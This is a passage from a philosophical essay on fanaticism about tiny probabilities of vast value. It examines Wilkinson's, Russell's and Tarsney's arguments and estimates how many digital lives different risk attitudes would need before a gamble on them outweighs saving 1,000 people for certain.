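According to Scale Independence, if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply every payoff in both by the same positive number. If saving one life for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, then saving 1,000 for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving 2,000. Wilkinson accepts that the principle fails for money, since the hundredth dollar may matter less than the first. Under totalism, though, every extra life adds the same value no matter how many there already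 are.

Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up Scale Independence or be extremely sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Suppose that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving lives is never better than saving 100 for certain, however many lives it might save. There are then two possibilities for certain benefits smaller than 100 lives:

- **The chance is sometimes better than a smaller benefit.** Say that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving some huge number is better than saving one life for certain. If we multiply both payoffs by 100, Scale Independence implies that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 100 times that number is better than saving 100 for certain. This contradicts the starting point, so Scale Independence has to go.
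- **The chance is never better than any certain benefit, however small.** Divide the range between one in a trillion and certainty into steps as fine as you like. At some step, no payoff at the lower probability is better than any payoff at the higher one. Otherwise we could use Scale Independence to resize the payoffs and build a chain like the devil's trades, ending with a one-in-a-trillion chance that is better than some certain benefit.

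The rule of ignoring all chances below 1 in 100,000 is an example of the second possibility. Two chances on either side of the threshold can be arbitrarily close, and nobody can estimate real probabilities precisely enough to tell them apart.

Fanatics are also sensitive to small differences in probability, since they think raising a probability from zero to one in a trillion can matter enormously. Wilkinson replies that going from impossible to possible is a difference in kind, whereas the threshold rule gives the same importance to a difference in degree.

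I think giving up Scale Independence is the more comfortable choice. Many people would take a 90% chance of saving two strangers over saving one for certain, but would refuse a 90% chance of doubling the world's population if the other 10% meant that everyone died. They think the right attitude to risk depends on how much is at stake. Totalism is a view about how good outcomes are, and does not obviously forbid this. Wilkinson answers that totalism has no privileged unit of value, so "one life" on one scale could equally be "a thousand" on another, and a ranking should not change with the choice of scale. One could reply that a life is a natural unit. Wilkinson considers a version of totalism with such a unit, but finds it less simple and sees no independent reason to adopt it.

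### Stochastic dominance and ancient Egypt

The next arguments rely on Stochastic Dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. The principle is that the dominating lottery is better. Wilkinson illustrates it with two lotteries like these:

| Lottery | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 2 |
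|---|---|---|
| A: value 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B: value 2 with probability 1/3, value 1 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

B dominates A, so even a very cautious person should agree that B is better. But the principle does not rank a long shot against a sure thing, because the long shot has a higher chance of a huge payoff and a lower chance of a modest one.

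This can change when we count value that the choice does not affect. The following example adapts a proof by Russell. There are four equally likely states of the world, and the numbers are happy lives:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe option plus background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
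| Risky option plus background | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With the background included, the safe option gives an equal chance of 1, 2, 3 or 4 lives, and the risky option gives an equal chance of 1, 2, 3 or 5, so the risky option now dominates. If we use a trillion states instead of four, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion and one lives dominates one life for certain in the same way.

Suppose the background lives are in ancient Egypt. If they should make no difference to a choice we face today, the risky option must also be better without them, as fanaticism requires. Someone who rejects fanaticism must let their ranking of the two options depend on their beliefs about ancient Egypt. Wilkinson calls this an updated Egyptology Objection, after an older argument against averageism, the view that the best outcome has the highest average welfare. An averageist deciding whether to have a child may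 need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because that affects whether the child will raise the average.

In the table, the background depends on the same chance event as the gamble, which is a strange thing to believe about Egypt. Wilkinson's own version uses a background that is independent of the gamble. Let v be the certain benefit, V the prize, ε the chance of winning it and B the background value. For any level of total value u, the safe option matters only if the background falls short of u by no more than v. The risky option matters only if the gamble succeeds and the background falls short by no more than V. The risky option is therefore at least as likely to reach u whenever

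ε × P(u − V ≤ B < u) ≥ P(u − v ≤ B < u).

If V is huge and the background is uncertain enough, this can hold for every u. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, whose scale factor is at least v/ε. Half the probability lies within one scale factor of the centre. To compare a guaranteed benefit of one life with a one-in-a-trillion gamble in this way, we would have to be unsure about the background by roughly a trillion lives.

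That is far more uncertainty than anyone should have about ancient Egypt, and Wilkinson grants that knowledge of Egyptian history may prevent the problem. Uncertainty about the rest of the universe is more likely to cause it. Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney's earlier argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has the right distribution to raise the problem for gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance, and probably for much longer odds.

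Beckstead and Thomas apply a similar argument to distant galaxies. Suppose we can either create some lives with a tiny probability or create a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. The second option is obviously better. Suppose also that some lives may exist in another galaxy, in exactly the cases where the second option would succeed. Once we count them, the second option gives a slightly lower chance that any lives exist at all, but a vastly larger number if they do. In at least one such case, a timid theory implies that the second option is no better.

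### Background Independence and the Indology Objection

Background Independence is the principle that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome of two lotteries never changes their ranking. In the claim about Egypt above, by contrast, the added amount is unknown. Theories with an upper limit on utility often violate Background Independence. If past good has already brought the world close to the limit, further lives add very little utility, so the ranking of two present options can depend on what actually happened in Egypt. Wilkinson considers this dependence on the actual past worse than dependence on mere uncertainty about it.

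Someone can avoid it by accepting Background Independence while still rejecting fanaticism, but then faces what Wilkinson calls the Indology Objection. Indology is the study of India's history and culture, and archaeologists know less about the ancient Indus Valley civilization than about Egypt. Suppose a donor is uncertain, in the way just described, about how much value that civilization contained:

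1. Because of this uncertainty, the risky option stochastically dominates the safe one, so the donor must rank it higher.
2. The donor could remove the uncertainty by spending years on research.
3. Whatever the research showed, the donor would then be adding a known amount to both options. By Background Independence, the risky option would be no better than the safe one.
4. The donor knows all this in advance but must still rank the risky option higher until the research is done.

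If the risky option were Dyson's positronium research and the safe one malaria nets, the donor would have to rank the research higher, even while knowing that anything they could discover about the Indus Valley would remove their reason for doing so. Wilkinson finds this far more absurd than fanaticism.

### Tarsney's argument against anti-fanaticism

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, treats fanaticism as the view that rationality requires us to give unlimited weight to small probabilities, and anti-fanaticism as the view that it requires us to give them only limited weight. Someone who rejects fanaticism can also reject anti-fanaticism, as permissivists do, by denying that rationality requires either.

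Real choices seldom offer a tiny chance of success where failure is otherwise certain. A donor trying to prevent human extinction, for instance, might lower its probability from 10% to 9.999%. Tarsney therefore states anti-fanaticism more generally, as the claim that there is some improvement large enough, and some change in probability small enough, that getting the improvement for certain is always better than moving that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better it is.

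This leads to a circle. To keep the example short, suppose the "small" change is one in four and the improvement is one extra happy life:

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each row adds one life in every state and then removes five in a single state. The anti-fanatic prefers each row to the one above, because a sure improvement outweighs a one-in-four chance of any loss, however large. But P4 guarantees only four lives, one fewer than P0. With a threshold of one in a trillion, the cycle would take a trillion steps and end the same way.

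The argument assumes only that preferences should not run in a circle, that a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, and that for every outcome there is a better one. These assumptions are much weaker than Wilkinson's. Tarsney thinks the ban on circles is the easiest to question, since a person who ignores probability differences below 10^−15 need not have a circle shorter than 10^15 steps. But he still regards giving up the ban as a serious drawback.

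Tarsney's result gives little support to premise 1, the claim that fanaticism is true. With stronger assumptions, including that any two prospects are comparable, Tarsney derives only a weak form of fanaticism that is compatible with an upper limit on utility. Tarsney recommends that people who dislike fanaticism become permissivists with incomplete preferences. Such a person could decline to rank a gamble on digital minds above or below malaria prevention.

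### The St Petersburg gamble

In the original St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on, which gives the game an infinite expected value. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism produces similar gambles even without expected value theory. Here is the construction as Russell gives it:

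1. Let the first prize be nothing. Choose a second prize so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first prize for certain, a third so large that a 1/8 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. Fanaticism guarantees that such prizes exist.
2. The gamble gives the first prize with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8 and so on.
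3. The whole gamble is at least as good as its chance of any one prize, and that chance alone is better than the previous prize for certain. So the gamble is better than every prize it can give.

Anyone who plays is therefore certain to get something worse than the gamble. This conflicts with an attractive dominance principle, that if one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, it is the better prospect. Given two separate runs of the same gamble, each is better than every possible outcome of the other, so the principle implies that each is better than the other, which is impossible.

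Russell uses such gambles to turn the Indology Objection against fanatics. Imagine two independent gambles with the same probabilities, where each prize in the second is one step up from the corresponding prize in the first. The second stochastically dominates the first, so the fanatic must rank it higher. Suppose the fanatic is about to learn the second gamble's result. Any result will be a single finite prize, and the first gamble is better than any such prize. The fanatic therefore ranks the second gamble higher while knowing that learning its result will reverse the ranking.

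This is the same kind of inconsistency that Wilkinson found in the donor studying the Indus Valley. Russell identifies the principle behind Wilkinson's objection as Negative Reflection. Under this principle, if one prospect would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is not better now. Negative Reflection and Stochastic Dominance together imply that fanaticism is false, so no sound argument for fanaticism can rely on both.

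### Russell's construction

The argument that unaffected events should not matter has a similar problem. Under the general principle, which Russell calls Separability, adding the same distant prospect to two nearby ones never changes their ranking, even if the distant prospect is uncertain.

Let V be a St Petersburg lottery that creates 2^n happy lives with probability 1/2^n. Then toss a separate coin. Lottery X creates one life if the coin lands heads and 2V − 1 if it lands tails. Lottery Y does the reverse. The table shows the first few cases:

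| | Heads, V = 2 | Heads, V = 4 | Heads, V = 8 | Tails, V = 2 | Tails, V = 4 | Tails, V = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 2V | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on. V gives one more life at each of these probabilities, so V stochastically dominates X. V dominates Y for the same reason.

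Suppose one lottery takes place here and another in a distant galaxy. By Separability, V in both places is better than X here and V there, which is better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as two copies of V. Two copies of V would therefore be better than X and Y together, even though the two arrangements are certain to turn out equally good.

If only the number of happy lives matters, nobody can consistently accept both Separability and Stochastic Dominance. A fanatic who keeps Stochastic Dominance must sometimes let events in a distant galaxy affect how they rank V against a plainly worse lottery. This kind of dependence was supposed to be a problem for people who reject fanaticism.

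Some of those people can avoid the contradiction by holding that the utility of each region of the universe has an upper limit and that the utility of the world is the sum of the utilities of its regions. On this view, Separability and Stochastic Dominance are both true and fanaticism is false. But, as Russell notes, the view also implies that moving happy lives from one galaxy to another can change how good the world is.

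### Are only infinite cases affected?

A natural defence of fanaticism is that these contradictions depend on lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Russell shows that if we restrict Separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, it is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and still leads to fanaticism. The example with four states needs only this restricted version of Separability. Beckstead and Thomas anticipate this defence in a footnote, saying that modest violations of separability might be acceptable but that timidity leads to dramatic ones.

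Russell doubts that the restriction has any independent support. The reason for believing Separability was that unaffected events are irrelevant, and this reason applies equally to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. If it is wrong about those lotteries, we should be less confident that it is right about the others.

Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, agrees that the restriction is unsatisfactory. It would allow a present decision to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game. Wilkinson adds that our real uncertainty about distant events often covers infinitely many possible values, even if we know that the total lies between 0 and 1,000. I think that last example is easy to accommodate, because expected value theory satisfies both principles when all the values lie within fixed limits. Uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is harder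 to accommodate, since that number may have no such limit.

Wilkinson instead restricts Separability to cases where the background is probabilistically independent of both options, so that we would learn nothing about the background from how either option turned out. This blocks Russell's construction, where the distant lottery depends on the same tosses as the nearby one. The restricted principle still supports fanaticism, because Wilkinson's heavy-tailed background is independent of both options.

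To justify the restriction, Wilkinson starts from the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another whatever the answer to some question, it is at least as good overall. Applied to questions with infinitely many answers, the principle conflicts with fanaticism for much the same reason as Negative Reflection does. Wilkinson therefore weakens it to cover only cases where every answer leaves us with the same two options, apart from a fixed amount of value added to both. Wilkinson reasons that if we can learn only how much to add to both options, we may as well rank them now. With two separate St Petersburg gambles, by contrast, learning the result of one changes what we are comparing.

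This is a good reply to Russell, and I find the weaker principle hard to deny. But although Wilkinson finds no contradiction between the new principles and fanaticism, he doesn't prove that there is none. The repaired argument also proves much more than fanaticism, because independent Separability and Stochastic Dominance together imply almost every verdict of expected value theory. They therefore rule out nearly all risk aversion about the number of lives. People who think it reasonable to prefer 10 lives for certain to a 51% chance of 20 have a reason to reject independent Separability that has nothing to do with tiny probabilities.

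Russell offers another repair, based on a sure-thing principle for finitely many cases. Combined with Background Independence, Stochastic Dominance and some assumptions about comparing and compensating for outcomes, it implies that positive fanaticism, negative fanaticism or both are true. To see why it might be only the negative one, let n be the number of happy lives, with negative numbers for equally bad ones, and let the utility of n be −2^(−n):

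| n | −10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Any larger number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −1,024 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Below 0 |

Happy lives can never raise utility from −1 to 0, so one happy life for certain is better than a 50% chance of any number. Bad lives can lower utility without limit. A one-in-a-thousand risk of ten bad lives has an expected utility of about −2.02, which is slightly worse than one bad life for certain. Even smaller risks are also worse than one certain bad life if they involve enough bad lives. Someone with this utility function would accept negative fanaticism about digital suffering and reject gambles on creating happy digital minds.

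### How strong is the case for premise 1?

Wilkinson thinks the arguments make fanaticism more plausible than any alternative. Russell thinks all the consistent views are very strange and that confidence in any of them is premature. *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson 2024), published in *Ethics* like Wilkinson's original paper, argues against fanaticism. Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* defends a form of fanaticism limited to rescue cases.

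The case against fanaticism depends heavily on how far we trust the intuition that it is absurd. Wilkinson cites studies in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss, and jurors were equally likely to convict whether fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. People who reason this badly about a 1% chance are poor judges of a one-in-a-trillion chance. But the arguments for fanaticism also rely on intuitions about extreme cases, so these findings weaken the arguments on both sides.

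Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and do not make enough gambles for rare successes to average out. Wilkinson replies that the world contains countless agents, and if all of them take good long shots, some will succeed. This reply works best when the gambles are independent. Bets on digital minds may not be independent, because if no computer can have experiences, every bet that depends on digital experience fails, however many people make them.

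I think the arguments make fanaticism a serious position, but a reasonable person need not accept it. They show that rejecting it has real drawbacks, and Russell shows that accepting it has similar ones. Wilkinson's repaired argument is the best of them, at least for someone who already accepts totalism and sees no reason for risk aversion about lives. Unlike premise 1, it also specifies a rate for trading probability against numbers, the same rate that expected value theory uses.

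## How large a digital population fanaticism requires

Without such a rate, we can conclude very little from fanaticism about an actual choice, because the number of lives needed could be a million or more than the universe can hold. So a fanatic can still deny premise 3, that the digital population is large enough, given the chance of affecting it.

### Three fanatics

Imagine three agents who care only about the number of lives at stake and who count a good digital life as equal to a human life saved. They disagree about what a chance p of x lives is worth:

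- The expected value maximizer values it at p × x.
- The probability squarer values it at p² × x, so halving the probability makes the gamble worth a quarter as much.
- The logarithmic agent values it at p × ln(1 + x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Every extra life counts for something, but for less than the one before.

All three are fanatics in the sense that Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The squarer follows risk-weighted expected utility theory, Lara Buchak's account of caution about risk, which multiplies the utility of a long shot's prize by a transformed probability. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this product can grow without limit unless utility has an upper bound. The logarithm grows very slowly, but it has no upper bound.

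Suppose each agent can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a gamble that achieves nothing if it fails. The table shows how many lives the prize must exceed for the agent to prefer the gamble when the probability of success is 10^-20. It also shows what the probability must exceed when the prize is 10^58 lives, a figure sometimes given for the number of simulated human lives the future could hold. The comparison is derived from the definitions and is not a published finding.

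| Agent | Takes the gamble when | Lives needed at probability 10^-20 | Probability needed for 10^58 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value maximizer | p × x > 1,000 | 1,000 ÷ 10^-20 = 10^23 | 1,000 ÷ 10^58 = 10^-55 |
| Probability squarer | p² × x > 1,000 | 1,000 ÷ 10^-40 = 10^43 | √(10^-55) ≈ 3 × 10^-28 |
| Logarithmic agent | p × ln(1 + x) > ln(1,001) | 1,001^(10^20) − 1 ≈ 10^(3 × 10^20) | 6.91 ÷ 133.55 ≈ 5% |

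Merely writing out the logarithmic agent's number of lives would take about 300 quintillion digits.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, defines fanaticism in terms of utility instead of lives. On that definition, the maximizer and the logarithmic agent both need a prize with more than 10^20 times the utility of 1,000 lives. They differ only in how many lives provide that much utility, which the definition does not specify.

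The difference between the agents also matters at less extreme odds. The illustrative donation has a 1 in 200 trillion chance of improving the lives of vast numbers of digital minds. To prefer it to saving 1,000 people with bednets, the maximizer needs more than 2 × 10^17 minds to be at stake, and the squarer needs more than 4 × 10^31. If 10^58 are at stake, the maximizer and the squarer both donate, but the logarithmic agent buys the bednets because it would need about 10^(6 × 10^14).

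These agents also respond differently to the devil's tickets. The maximizer and the squarer accept all 50,000 trades. For the logarithmic agent, a ticket for 10^n years is worth about 0.999^n × 2.3n, which peaks when n is about 1,000, so this agent stops after roughly 1,000 trades with a ticket that has a 37% chance of working. It would resume trading for a better offer, so stopping there is not timidity. With a ticket for 10^2,000 years, it would need about a hundredfold increase in years to accept each 0.1% fall in probability, and the devil offers only a tenfold increase.

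### A limit on the number of minds

Bostrom's mugger would eventually get a wallet from each of these agents because he can keep raising his offer, which a charity cannot do. If the chance that he keeps his word is one in 10 quadrillion, the maximizer gives up one happy day once the mugger promises more than 10^16 happy days. The squarer refuses until the promise reaches 10^32, and the logarithmic agent until it reaches about 10^(3 × 10^15).

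If the future can hold at most 10^58 lives, the logarithmic agent will turn down every gamble on digital minds with less than a 5% chance of success when it could instead save 1,000 people for certain. Other fanatics can require even higher probabilities. Suppose an agent counts the first 1,000 lives in full and values any larger number x at 1,000 + 0.01 × ln(x/1,000). This function has no upper bound, so the agent is a fanatic. But it values 10^58 lives at only about 1,001.3, so it will choose the gamble over saving 1,000 people for certain only if the probability of success is at least about 99.9%.

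We can bring the required probability as close to 1 as we like by replacing 0.01 with a smaller number. The same construction works for any finite limit on the number of minds, so premise 1 alone does not imply premise 3 under any such limit.

That last agent is contrived. It refuses a 99.8% chance of 10^58 lives in order to keep 1,000 for certain, which is consistent with fanaticism but looks as bad as the refusals that make timidity unattractive. The logarithmic agent is harder to dismiss. Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity using two coin tosses, the second of which offers 10^80 happy years instead of 10^10 but adds an extra second of misery. The larger prize has eight times the logarithmic utility of the smaller, so on any sensible scale for misery the agent chooses the second toss, as most people would.

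### When larger prizes are less likely

The probability may fall as the prize grows, though the comparisons so far treat the two as independent. Kosonen describes two arguments that it should. Baumann holds that the more the mugger promises, the less likely we should think he is to deliver, and that the probability should fall faster than the utility rises. Robin Hanson has suggested that where many individuals exist, they cannot all have total control over one another's existence, so someone's credence in having such control over x others should fall in proportion to x.

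Suppose the chance of affecting x digital minds is 1/x. The gamble is then worth one life to the maximizer, whatever x is, which is far below 1,000. It is worth 1/x to the squarer, so a larger population makes it less attractive. The same is true for the logarithmic agent once the population is large. All three are still fanatics, because for any fixed probability some prize would be large enough to move them, but no gamble of this kind offers a large enough prize for its probability.

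Kosonen replies that Hanson's argument has less force when the mugger promises his victim a longer life, since it is less surprising to have great control over one's own future. This reply does not help a donor who wants to affect digital minds, because they are other individuals. A better reply is that the donor has only a slight influence on whether digital minds exist, which many other people and institutions also affect. Even so, the donor cannot assume that a probability estimated for a modest population also applies to 10^58 lives.

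The distribution of possible futures might also have the opposite effect. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence supports a probability distribution over the value of humanity's future that has no defined expected value, as with a Cauchy distribution. In the upper tail of a Cauchy distribution, the chance of exceeding a value falls to about a tenth when the value rises tenfold. The maximizer then cannot safely ignore values above 10^58, or above any other cutoff, because each tenfold range of values adds about as much to the expected value as the one before. For the squarer, a prize ten times as large and a tenth as likely is worth only a tenth as much. The published version of the paper (2026) discusses switching to a risk-sensitive theory as one way out of the difficulty but does not endorse it.

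### Slight changes in probability, and harms

The squarer's figure of 10^43 assumes that the chance of success starts at zero. A donor might instead think there is already an even chance that a vast digital population will flourish, and hope to raise that chance by 10^-20. To the squarer, going from 1/2 to 1/2 + δ is worth (1/2 + δ)² − (1/2)² per life, which is almost exactly δ. The population needed to outweigh 1,000 lives is then about 10^23, the same as for the maximizer. If the chance starts at 1%, it is about 5 × 10^24. Squaring probabilities therefore does little to discount a small increase in the chance of something already fairly likely.

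The squarer is cautious about creating happy minds, but gives a tiny risk of creating miserable ones about twice the weight that the maximizer does. Suppose a donor can either spare 1,000 people a miserable life or remove a risk of p = 10^-20 that x digital minds will have equally miserable lives. The maximizer removes the risk if x is more than 10^23. Under risk-weighted theory, the squarer squares the chance of avoiding the bad outcome, which is 1 − p. The risk therefore has a weight of 1 − (1 − p)², or nearly 2p, and the squarer removes it if x is more than about 5 × 10^22.

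More generally, a risk-averse agent regards a gamble as no better than getting its average outcome for certain. A 10^-20 risk of 10^23 miserable lives averages 1,000 miserable lives, so an agent who is risk-averse about harms must consider it at least as bad as 1,000 for certain. The logarithmic formula breaks down for large losses, so the agent's treatment of them depends on how we extend the formula. If the extension is risk-averse, the agent's threshold is no higher than the maximizer's 10^23. A fanatic who wants a much higher threshold for digital suffering has to be risk-seeking about harms, and few people find that attractive when the possible harm is enormous.

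### How the reasons for fanaticism limit the choice

How much freedom a defender of fanaticism has to choose the most convenient of these rates depends on why they accept fanaticism.

The continuum argument doesn't rule out any of the three agents, because each has transitive rankings and will always accept a slightly lower probability for some larger prize. To make up for a 0.1% fall in probability, the maximizer needs about 0.1% more lives and the squarer about 0.2% more. The increase the logarithmic agent needs depends on how many lives are already on offer.

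Wilkinson's wording is stricter than the version Beckstead and Thomas use. Wilkinson requires the large prize to be large enough on every scale that could represent the same values, and adds a similar clause to Minimal Trade-Offs. The logarithmic agent fails this test because no single prize works at every scale. For this agent, a 10% chance of 10^58 lives is better than 1,000 lives for certain, with an expected value of 13.4 against 6.9. If we multiply both prizes by 10 billion, the certain option is better, by 29.9 to 15.7. But a reader who merely finds the devil's trades attractive doesn't need this clause, and without it the logarithmic agent counts as fanatical just as the others do.

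Wilkinson's further arguments use Background Independence, on which adding a fixed amount of value to every outcome never changes a ranking, and Scale Independence, on which multiplying every outcome's value by a fixed positive amount never does. The logarithmic agent violates both. Because it violates Background Independence, whether it should fund digital minds depends on whether the formula counts past lives. If past lives count and 10^11 people have already lived, saving 1,000 more adds only about 10^-8 to the agent's utility, while 10^58 more lives add about 108. The probability needed for the gamble then drops from 5% to about one in 11 billion.

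For agents who maximize expected utility, the two principles together leave only one rate. The argument runs as follows, with u(x) as the utility of x lives:

1. By Background Independence, adding one life to every outcome never changes a ranking. The functions u(x + 1) and u(x) must therefore rank all lotteries alike, and two utility functions do this only if they differ in nothing but their zero and their unit. So u(x + 1) = α × u(x) + β for some fixed α above zero and some fixed β.
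2. Each extra life therefore adds α times as much utility as the one before. If α is 1, utility is linear. If α is anything else, utility is exponential.
3. If α is below 1, the additions shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Utility then has an upper bound, and the agent is not a fanatic about good lives. Russell's function −2^(−n), which supports only negative fanaticism, is of this kind.
4. If α is above 1, the agent is a fanatic but violates Scale Independence. With u(x) = 2^x, one life for certain is better than a 30% chance of two, but a 30% chance of 20 is far better than ten for certain.
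5. Only linear utility is left, and maximizing expected linear utility is expected value theory.

*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) describes the result behind the first two steps as well known. Economists call the principle wealth invariance. Within expected utility theory, only linear and exponential utility functions satisfy it, for fractional amounts as well as whole ones. The paper also notes that for agents with exponential utility, the certainty equivalent of a gamble, meaning the sure amount they find just as good, does not scale up with the stakes.

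Rejecting Scale Independence would not help a fanatic who keeps Background Independence and expected utility theory. The only other option is the exponential function with α above 1, which makes an agent more willing to gamble than the maximizer. If each extra life adds 1% more utility than the last, a 10^-20 chance of saving about 5,600 lives is better than saving 1,000 for certain.

Scale Independence without Background Independence is less restrictive. According to *Utility-based acceptability indices* (2023), only linear functions have certainty equivalents that scale exactly with the stakes. That result must assume the function is smooth at zero, because the square root of x also scales this way for good outcomes, and its mirror image can cover bad ones. An agent with square-root utility needs more than 10^43 lives at a probability of 10^-20, just as the squarer does.

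Wilkinson's defence of Scale Independence closes this gap, though, because it relies on totalism having neither an absolute zero of value nor a special unit. If the zero is arbitrary, doubling every value measured from one zero and then halving every value measured from another adds the same amount to every value. Someone who accepts Scale Independence for every choice of zero must therefore also accept Background Independence, which rules out the square root.

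Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, accepts principles similar to those used in that defence but warns that they do not follow from the freedom to choose a scale. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit gives the same temperatures new numbers, but replacing 1,000 lives with a million changes the outcome itself, so the claim that the ranking stays the same is a further substantive axiom.

Goodsell's axioms also concern gaps in utility, which he defines by gambles. One outcome is halfway between two others if it is as good as an even chance of either. For the logarithmic agent, 999 lives are halfway between none and 999,999. The agent satisfies Goodsell's axioms when gaps are measured this way. The axioms constrain the number of lives only if each additional life adds the same utility, which is the point in dispute. A defender of fanaticism who finds the logarithmic agent reasonable can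 fairly ask for an independent argument for that assumption.

### Agents outside expected utility theory

The derivation assumes expected utility theory, which the squarer rejects. Adding b lives to every outcome adds b to the squarer's valuation of a gamble, and multiplying every outcome by k multiplies the valuation by k. The squarer therefore satisfies both independence principles but still needs 10^43 lives where the maximizer needs 10^23. Safra and Segal show in *Constant Risk Aversion, The Dual Theory, and the Gini Inequality Index* that further axioms are needed to single out a specific formula for preferences that satisfy both principles.

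Wilkinson's Indology Objection supplies part of the missing argument. The squarer values a 10^-20 chance of saving 10^40 lives, considered on its own, at one life, and so prefers to save 1,000 lives for certain. But if the squarer is also uncertain how many lives there are in some distant place, with the heavy-tailed distribution that Wilkinson uses and a spread of about 10^23 lives, the gamble stochastically dominates the safe option and the squarer has to prefer it. Learning the true number of distant lives would reverse this preference, whatever the number was. Wilkinson aimed the objection at people who reject fanaticism, but it applies equally to a fanatic whose rate is more cautious than the maximizer's.

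A theorem points the same way. Mu and colleagues report that Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz proved it for lotteries in which every power of the payoff has a finite average. Among these lotteries, the expected value is the only measure that respects stochastic dominance and adds up when we combine independent lotteries. The theorem does not cover Wilkinson's example, because no such measure exists for tails as heavy as a Cauchy distribution's.

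A defender who accepts fanaticism because of the devil's trades can therefore keep a very demanding rate of exchange between probability and lives, and may never find a digital population large enough to meet it. One who relies on Background Independence and Scale Independence within expected utility theory is committed to expected value theory, the strongest commitment of the three. Wilkinson comes close to embracing this, concluding that since we have to accept fanaticism, "we might as well accept expected value theory too". Wilkinson's reason is only that fanaticism was the usual objection to expected value theory and is no longer a good one. The two principles give a stronger reason, and they fix the rate, so the defender can't choose a more demanding one. If digital and human lives count equally, a chance p of x digital lives is better than saving 1,000 people whenever p × x is more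 than 1,000. With 10^58 lives at stake, premise 3 fails only if the donor puts the chance of success at 10^-55 or lower.

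## How digital minds could outweigh human interests

The figure of 10^58 applies to a future that may never come about, and the lives in it count only if digital minds matter morally. Premise 2 depends on whether such a future is possible and whether digital minds matter, since it holds that there is some chance of affecting vast numbers of digital lives and that these lives add value without limit.

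### Where the largest numbers come from

The figure of 10^58 goes back to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which is also online as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. Bostrom imagines a civilization that sends out self-replicating probes at close to the speed of light. The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how far they can get, but they could still reach about 10^20 stars. The civilization surrounds each star with solar collectors and uses the energy to run simulated human brains. The calculation then goes as follows:

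1. A star like the Sun gives off about 10^26 watts, enough for about 10^47 operations per second on extremely efficient computers.
2. Computers around 10^20 such stars could perform 10^67 operations per second.
3. A typical star keeps shining for about 10^18 seconds, so the total is 10^85 operations.
4. Simulating one brain takes about 10^18 operations per second, or 10^27 for 100 years of experience.
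5. Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives.

Bostrom also assumes that there are no alien civilizations and that the simulated people live happily. If a tenth of the stars instead had a planet that housed a billion biological humans for a billion years, there would be only about 10^35 lives, so nearly all the potential lives are digital.

Bostrom regards 10^58 as a lower bound on the possible number of lives, because a civilization could wait for the universe to cool and then compute more efficiently. One reader of the online version cites a physical upper limit of about 10^120 operations, which would allow some 10^93 lives. Even that number would make little difference to the logarithmic agent, who would still want about a 3% chance of success before giving up 1,000 lives for certain.

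Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, reaches 10^54 digital lives differently, assuming that a digital mind needs as much power as a human brain, about 20 watts, and that only 1% of starlight goes to running such minds. The figure of a thousandth of a watt in the table follows from Bostrom's other numbers.

| | Bostrom | Newberry |
|---|---|---|
| Stars within reach | 10^20 | 10^21 |
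| Power needed for each mind | 0.001 watts | 20 watts |
| Share of starlight used | All | 1% |
| Duration | 3 × 10^10 years | 10^12 years |
| Lives of 100 years each | 10^58 | 10^54 |

A difference of four orders of magnitude hardly matters to the maximizer. Newberry points out a more serious problem, that Bostrom's figure is the number of people who could exist, not the number we should expect. Newberry estimates the expected number at about 10^30. Someone who accepts that estimate can't give 10^58 lives a probability above 10^-28, because a 10^-28 chance of that many lives already adds 10^30 to the expected total.

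But 10^30 looks too low by Newberry's own reasoning. Newberry thinks it unduly sceptical to regard intergalactic travel as nearly impossible, and even a one-in-a-million chance of 10^54 lives would bring the expected number to at least 10^48.

### What experts expect in the coming decades

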